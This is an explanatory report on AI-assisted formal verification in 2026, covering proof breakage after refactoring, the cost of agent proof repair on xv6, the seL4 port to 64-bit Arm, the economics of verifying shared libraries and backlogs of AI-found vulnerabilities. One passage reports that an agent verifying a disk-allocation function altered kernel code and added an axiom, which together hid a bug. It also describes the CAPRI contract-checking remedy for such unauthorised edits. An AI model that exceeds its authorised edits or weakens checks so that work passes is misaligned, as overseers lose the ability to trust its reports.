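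Secrecy is harder to specify than correct output because it involves comparing two runs, which must look the same to an attacker if they differ only in a secret. If the attacker can measure time, the machine model must also include how long each instruction takes, which depends on caches and other details that models of an instruction set usually leave out. For cryptographic code, developers can instead prove that the key doesn't affect which branches the code takes or which memory addresses it uses. This removes the most common leaks, as long as the processor's speed doesn't depend on the key in some other way.

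Floating-point arithmetic doesn't follow all the rules of ordinary algebra. In the usual 64-bit format, (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 equals 2⁵³, because each added 1 is lost in rounding, while 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) equals 2⁵³ + 2. A specification for a numerical program therefore has to state how large an error is acceptable, and the proof has to account for rounding errors through every operation. Kaashoek and Zeldovich left floating-point arithmetic out of their processor model because xv6 doesn't need it.

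A dynamically linked program loads its libraries from separate files when it starts, so updating a library can change the code that runs even though the program's own binary stays the same. The x86 proof that Leip describes avoids this by covering a statically linked program. A proof about a dynamically linked program would have to assume a specification for each library, and someone would have to prove that every new version meets it.

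Keles pointed out that there is no formula to prove for user interfaces. An agent could probably still prove narrow properties, for example that "undo" restores the previous document.

### How much of a proof survives an edit?

A proof often refers to details of the program's text, so an edit can break it without changing what the program does. A small example in Lean:

```
def twice (n : Nat) := n + n

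theorem twice_even (n : Nat) : twice n % 2 = 0 := by
  unfold twice
  omega
```

The first step replaces `twice n` with `n + n`, and `omega` does the arithmetic. Now a programmer moves the sum into a helper function:

```
def addSelf (n : Nat) := n + n
def twice (n : Nat) := addSelf n
```

The theorem is still true, but the proof fails because the first step leaves `addSelf n` in the goal, and `omega` does not unfold that definition. Changing the first step to `unfold twice addSelf` fixes the proof.

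*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga and Li, 2026) measures how often existing correctness proofs fail after a program is refactored. Mandiga and Li made 458 altered versions of programs from the VERINA benchmark, each with a Lean proof that it behaves exactly like the original. They then rechecked the old correctness proofs, unedited, against the altered programs.

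| Who wrote the proof | Body given a temporary name | Code moved into a helper | Operands swapped or condition inverted | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (46 tasks) | 100% | 4% | 44% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (31 tasks) | 100% | 13% | 72% | 59% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B (26 tasks) | 100% | 26% | 68% | 65% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B (29 tasks) | 100% | 27% | 72% | 65% |

Adding a temporary name is a trivial change, and including it raises every average. Without it, 12% of the human proofs survived, compared with 32% to 44% of the models' proofs. The human proofs did worse largely because nearly all of them begin with `unfold`, as the example does. VERINA's developers wrote them to check the benchmark, not to withstand edits.

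These low figures make maintenance look harder than it is. Mandiga and Li could try the repair shown above, adding the helper's name to an existing step, on 139 of the failures that occurred after code had moved into a helper. It worked on 109 of them. However, the programs are very short, and all the edits preserve behaviour, whereas adding a feature also changes what has to be proved.

No style of proof survived every kind of edit. Some proofs first state the function's full definition as a separate fact and then work from that. These survived the move to a helper in all six tasks where they occurred, compared with 6 of 31 tasks for other proofs. But they failed in all three tasks where an edit changed the formula, while proofs that let Lean simplify the function usually survived.

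### What agents spend on repair

Modular proofs, in which callers rely only on a function's specification, limit how far a change spreads. For each function in xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept the specification, the machine instructions and the proof in separate files, and used a fourth file to connect the function's proof to the proofs of the functions it calls.

This helps less with a binary, because one extra instruction moves all the code after it and changes the target of every jump into that code. A new compiler version can also choose different instructions throughout. Few people would want to redo a proof after every compilation, so the two researchers had agents do it. The agents also wrote scripts to make later repairs easier, for example by replacing numerical addresses with names.

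The project moved to a new version of the xv6 source 26 times. A typical update changed 2,822 lines of written specification and proof, about 0.2% of the 1.27 million in the finished project. For 25 of the updates, the transcripts also show how long the repair took:

- The median was 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts from a person.
- The quickest took 2 minutes and the slowest 12.2 hours. In the slowest, the C code gained a new check, so a specification had to change, and most of the kernel's addresses moved as well.
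- Together the repairs took 39.5 hours, or 1.8% of the agents' time on the project.

The whole project cost under $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, so the agents cost about $2 per repair on average. Paying per token would have cost far more. Even the slowest repair would fit into a weekly release schedule, though 12 hours is a long wait for an urgent security fix.

Changing specifications and invariants was much slower. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents wrote new proofs with little supervision but tended to fall back on the old design when asked to revise existing ones. When the team changed its model of shared memory, one agent spent about two days redesigning a single set of proofs without settling on a plan. Two other agents then reviewed the design about ten times within a few hours, after which the first agent finished the proofs in two hours.

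On seL4, too, the laborious change was the one that broke properties other proofs relied on, and it took people about a person-year. The kernels and the changes differ too much for a direct comparison, but in both projects the effort depended less on how much code changed than on whether the invariants still held.

Automated proof repair is older than these agents. PUMPKIN PATCH, a 2018 tool, learned a repair from how a person had fixed a related proof. A later tool, Sisyphus, relied on a developer to supply key missing pieces. The agent described in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) goes further by fixing faults that tests expose in a verified compiler and updating the compiler's correctness proofs to match.

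An agent with this much freedom may also change things it should leave alone. *CAPRI* (2026) calls a repair a "false success" if it builds but alters more than the developer authorised. Its remedy is a machine-readable contract that marks the text the agent may edit, and a separate program that checks the agent's changes against that contract. In the xv6 project, an agent was asked to verify the function that allocates files on disk. It altered the kernel's code and added an axiom, and together these changes hid a bug the agent had not noticed.

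### What did it cost to move seL4 to 64-bit Arm?

Engineers apparently made the largest recent extension of a verified system with little or no help from AI agents. By April 2022 they had begun adapting the seL4 proofs to 64-bit Arm processors, starting from a copy of the specification for RISC-V. Proofcraft announced the proof of functional correctness in April 2024 and the proof of integrity, which means that applications can't change data without permission, in April 2025. In August 2026 it completed the proof of confidentiality, which means that applications can't read data without permission.

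Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, but there is no published cost. Neither Proofcraft's news page nor the community announcement, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, mentions AI agents. Zhang et al. (2026) have applied language models to seL4's theorems in separate research. The port took over four years, but this is only a rough indication of the effort because Proofcraft was also working on other parts of seL4 during that time, including a proof for mixed-criticality systems, in which vital and less important tasks share a processor.

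Much of the work of porting seL4's proof to a new processor family goes into virtual memory, because each family translates addresses differently. *Reducing the reliance on verification experts for seL4 proofs* (Klein, 2023) identifies the shortage of experts as a bottleneck and sets out plans to cut maintenance costs and automate some tasks, including verifying seL4 on each new hardware platform within a processor family. Proofcraft is also separating the parts of the proof that depend on the processor from those that don't, so that future ports can reuse more of the work.

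Agents have moved large proofs between proof assistants much faster. CompCert went from Rocq to Lean in six weeks, and an agent moved the xv6 proof between the same two systems with far less supervision than the original proof had needed. Those jobs were easier in one respect, because the theorems stayed the same, while the Arm port needed new theorems about different code on a different processor.

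### Are long generated proofs harder to maintain?

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* calls its agent's first-draft proofs "verbose and brittle". In one example, the human proof splits a definition into its parts and proves all the easy ones with a single command. The agent's first version handles each part separately, including a long run of lines that each contain only the word `done`. If someone later adds another easy part in the middle, the human proof should still work, but the agent's lines will no longer match the goals. Aria's tidying stage is meant to remove such patterns, and in this case it produced a proof about as short as the human one.

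On xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich deliberately had agents replace many commands that search for a proof with detailed steps for each case. Those commands make the proof text shorter but slow to check. A person would find the longer proofs tedious to maintain, but agents were doing the maintenance.

People usually answer worries about proof length by saying that nobody has to maintain a generated proof, because an agent can write another. Some evidence supports this. Aria replaced every proof in the core of Iris in 16 days, and the Lean version of the xv6 proof was half as long as the original and about five times as fast to check.

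Writing a new proof after each change would still be expensive. At about $14,000 for a proof about one library binary, a new proof every week would cost about $730,000 a year. If an average repair took the same share of the original effort as on xv6, about 0.07%, it would cost about $10, or roughly $500 a year for weekly repairs. These figures combine two very different projects, but repairs to library proofs would have to take a far larger share of the original effort than on xv6 before starting from scratch made sense.

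An agent also can't freely replace the specification, because people have approved it. The definitions behind xv6's main theorem take up 4,627 lines, not counting the processor model. People also need to know what the project has and hasn't proved, which is difficult when agents produce so much text. One bullet point in the xv6 project's 165,505 lines of design notes recorded that the theorem about surviving power failures was vacuous, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. The researchers found out only near the end of the project, when they asked an agent to file away the finished work and it replied that this part wasn't finished.

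## Who would pay for verified software, and who would adopt it?

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He expected AI to make proofs cheap enough to be worthwhile. Agents also write code faster than people can read it, and he would rather have an agent prove its code correct than have a person check it. Developers would state the properties they want and never look at the code, just as they ignore the machine code that a compiler produces. He suspected that the last obstacle would be culture, because engineers would have to realise that formal verification had become practical.

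*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gave a speed-up of 3 to 10 times over several years as the most plausible outcome without a major effort. A year later, that prediction has held up well. The proof about xv6 took roughly a 27th of the human labour that a proof of its size would once have required.

There is less evidence that proofs are replacing code review. Most of the large proofs of 2026 are about code that people wrote, and experts still had to read the specifications. According to Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*, companies that sell coding agents typically use "verifying" to mean that the agent runs tests, criticises its own output or asks another model to judge it. The add-on that packages Boris Cherny's method had about 2,500 downloads a month in late November, according to Pi's listing, which is very few for a developer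 tool.

Amazon is an exception. Clark Barrett, who co-created the SMT solver cvc5, told Latent Space that Amazon's production systems call cvc5 billions of times a day. These calls are automatic queries rather than long proofs by agents, but they suggest that formal reasoning spreads more easily when a product hides it from users.

### Stable specifications and failures elsewhere

Sceptics reply that most programs have no stable specification. An online shop, for example, may change its discount rules every month. An agent could redo the proof each time, but someone would have to state every new rule precisely, and a wrong discount costs little. One participant in the online discussion *I don't think formal verification really addresses most day-to-day programming problems* considers everyday programming "barely worth having tests for", but thinks specifications for the low-level code everybody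 depends on would be a huge improvement.

The proofs of 2026 fit that division, since they cover compression, encryption, compilers and kernels. But agents can also do useful work without a specification. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude translate the standard implementation of Python into Lean line by line and test each translation against real Python before proving anything about it. By November, the translations that had passed a second agent's review covered 4,071 functions, about 16% of the whole. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. However, proving how Python behaves doesn't establish that its users want that behavior.

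Sceptics also argue that most failures happen outside the code that anyone would verify. In April 2026 KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project, lost $292 million through its bridge, a system that moves assets between blockchains. Runtime Verification's analysis found that every audited component on the blockchain had behaved as specified. The attackers had compromised the operational systems around those components, and a proof about the blockchain code would not have covered those systems.

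The objection is strong for a payment service but fairly weak for an old, shared C library that reads untrusted files. In 2014, a bug in OpenSSL called Heartbleed let attackers read a server's memory 64 kilobytes at a time, including passwords and private keys. According to Runtime Verification's *The risk of open source code* (2026), it exposed two thirds of the web's encrypted traffic. A proof of memory safety covering the faulty function would have ruled the bug out. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors, a share typical of large C and C++ programs.

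### Everyone benefits, so nobody pays

Shared libraries are the best candidates for proof, but their users have little reason to pay for one. Suppose a thousand companies use a library, and each expects its bugs to cost $1,000 over the next few years. A proof that removes those bugs costs $220,000, the estimate for OpenSSL. It would save the companies

1,000 × $1,000 = $1 million

between them, over four times its price. But no single company will spend $220,000 to save $1,000, and each would benefit just as much if another paid. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

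Falling proof costs attract buyers only slowly. The cost in this example would have to fall 220-fold before one of the companies would pay for the proof on its own. At Epoch AI's average rate of 13-fold a year, that would take a little over two years, and the drop would apply only to the cost of tokens, not to the time people spend reviewing the specification. Falling prices also give every company a reason to wait. A large cloud provider with $300,000 at stake would gain from paying today, so the first private buyers are likely to be firms with unusually large losses to avoid.

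Blockchain companies fit this description, because a bug can cost them or their customers millions within minutes. In July 2023, attackers used a flaw in the compiler for Vyper, a language for Ethereum programs, to take more than $60 million from the exchange Curve and other projects. Charles Cooper, who had accidentally introduced the flaw, later co-founded the verification company Sequent, and Curve became its first paying customer. Dina reports in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (2026) that Sequent's tool has proved a limit on what any user can take from depositors in one type of Curve pool, whatever actions the user takes and in whatever order. Lorica argues that proofs also have a private benefit unrelated to security, because they can speed up development, as they did for lean-zip.

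Investors seem to expect more customers. Sequent raised $2.2 million in November 2026, a month after &Truth, which builds on Lean, raised $70 million. The funding is a sign of demand, but it doesn't show that the tools work. &Truth says that AI speeds up verification at least 100-fold and that its own automation adds another factor of 100, but Kim (2026) points out in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* that the announcement included no benchmark results. &Truth's chief science officer, Ilya Sergey, had achieved about a fourfold gain with Claude on Move's borrow checker.

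### Public money, gifts and rules

Governments can fund work that goes unfunded because of the free-rider problem. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a programme with a budget of about £60 million according to MATS, a research training programme. Safeguarded AI originally aimed to show that powerful AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and to build international agreement that such systems should run only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that AI then advanced faster than expected and agreement became less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training models to building open-source verification tools, and made cybersecurity the first application.

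Ammann cites as a precedent the HACMS programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency. In that programme, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. A later DARPA competition produced systems that find, confirm and patch bugs automatically. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) describes how the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) took on making that work usable after the competition. Maintenance is the usual weakness of public research, and Ammann lists it as an open question for the tools from Safeguarded AI, which ends in 2027.

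Companies can also give the work away. Theorem has a free offer for open-source projects, and so does OpenAI, whose offer is called Patch the Planet, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. Seven AI and cloud companies contributed $12.5 million in March 2026 to help maintainers sort and fix the bugs that AI finds, according to the Atlantic Council. Donations can reach the most important libraries, but donors choose the projects and can stop at any time.

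Donors support verification for longer when they depend on the software themselves. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, and the Rust Foundation launched a contest in November 2024 to verify Rust's standard library. Volunteers and researchers wrote contracts by hand until progress stalled around October 2025, with only a small fraction of the library covered. An AWS team then built Autoharness, which sets up a verification problem for every eligible function without changing the source code. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* calls the result an order-of-magnitude jump.

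Rules could make private companies pay instead. If liability law raised each company's stake in the example from $1,000 to $50,000, five of them could cover the proof by sharing the cost. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes partway toward this by requiring manufacturers to take due care over the components they build into their products. OpenSSF (2026) explains how attestations, which are statements about who has checked a component, can help them meet that duty. The Act does not require proofs, but a proof would be an unusually strong attestation because a buyer can run the checker instead of trusting whoever signed the statement. The buyer also needs to know that the proof is about the version it has installed, which it can confirm by comparing two files if the theorem is about a binary.

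A government buyer could write the same demand into its contracts. The contract would have to name the properties and functions to be verified, since a supplier could otherwise meet a requirement for "formally verified software" with a theorem about one call to one function. Insurers could charge less for verified systems, but they set premiums from past claims, and so few verified systems exist that there would be little claims data to use. Rules about due care and purchasing therefore look more promising for now, at least for products that are sold.

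### Combining proofs from different tools

Shared funding makes more sense if one group can use another's proof in its own. This is rarely possible today because each tool has its own model of programs and memory, so a proof can usually be combined only with others from the same tool. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* calls this problem "Formal Babel".

Suppose one team verifies the absolute-value function in Lean, using unbounded integers, and proves that the result is never negative. Another team uses Rocq to verify a program that takes this result as an array index, and assumes that it is never negative. Both proofs are valid, but if the program runs with 32-bit integers, it can try to read index −2³¹. Before anyone can combine the two theorems, somebody must prove that "integer" means the same thing in both.

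Galois asks for three foundations:

| Foundation | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One extensible model of each major language, connected to models of operating systems and hardware | VST, a tool for verifying C programs, which uses CompCert's model of C | agreement among dozens of incompatible models, and coverage of the odd features that real software relies on |
| Verified translation between languages and into machine code | CompCert, and AI translation of old code in DARPA's TRACTOR project | verified compilers that match the performance of ordinary ones, and proofs that translated programs behave as before |
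| Shared logic and libraries for verification tools | CSLib, an open-source library of computer science in Lean | proofs that combine across tools and languages |

The proofs of autumn 2026 did little to reduce the confusion. Three groups used three processor models and two proof assistants, so DeepMind, in its proof about Signal, could not simply cite a theorem about one of the 123 libraries. But agents have made moving proofs much cheaper, as the ports of CompCert and xv6 to Lean showed. Galois wants more such ports and fewer new tools.

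Ammann wants to change how people store proofs as well. ARIA's plan is a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof and, after a change, rechecks only what the change affects. Many agents could then work on the same proof without rebuilding the whole project. Ammann also wants certificates that would let a supplier prove something about its confidential code to an outsider, such as a regulator, without revealing the code.

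### Verified patches need maintainers too

Verified software may go unused even when its proof is free and complete. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified library for secure connections that took ten years to develop. Few people adopted it, partly because its functions differ from OpenSSL's and every application would have needed rewriting. Verified code can also be slower, or hard to fit into an existing build. Firefox's developers had trouble with HACL\* because the generated code did not match their style.

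A proof about the library that people already use avoids all this, because users change nothing and get any bug fixes with the next version. The maintainers have to do the work instead, reviewing each fix before they accept it.

Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities shows how little time they have. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the figures for May 2026, and a dashboard by Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

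| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed in the projects' own code | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers were faster than 97 fixes for 23,019 candidates suggests, because only 1,596 reports had reached them. Anthropic did not have enough people to check the rest. But maintainers are also a bottleneck. Between the two dates they received 3,491 more reports and released 532 fixes, or about 21 reports and three fixes a day. The number of reported but unfixed bugs tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Fixing them all at that rate would take almost four years. The real backlog is smaller, since some reports are mistaken or describe bugs not worth fixing. Maintainers have also had little time to deal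 with the newest reports.

*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, called it odd that so few of the bugs had patches and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic publishes details of each bug once its disclosure period ends, so outsiders can now check some of them.

Maintainers can no longer dismiss AI reports as junk, but they still have to sort them. Mythos overrated the severity of 13 of 27 findings with entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announces free scans whose results go straight to maintainers without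 human review. This removes Anthropic's bottleneck by giving maintainers more to check, and Anthropic acknowledges in *OSS Scanner* that many projects already have more reports than they can handle.

So far, proofs have added to the work of patching software. OpenNET reports that the project on 123 libraries alone produced fixes for hundreds of bugs. Galois hopes that proofs will end the race to patch vulnerabilities.

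A fix with a proof should take less time to review. The proof shows that the crash is gone, so the maintainer only has to judge whether the patch changes anything else. If the agent has also proved that a patch to an image library changes the library's behavior only for files with a negative width, a maintainer can probably approve it in minutes. Nobody seems to have measured whether maintainers accept such patches faster.

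Few maintainers could look after the proofs themselves, since any edit to the code might break a proof that nobody on the project can read. An outside service could store the proofs and have agents repair them after each release, much as OSS-Fuzz has done for fuzzing since 2016. The service would need to contact maintainers only when an agent finds a bug or when a change to the program requires someone to approve a new specification.
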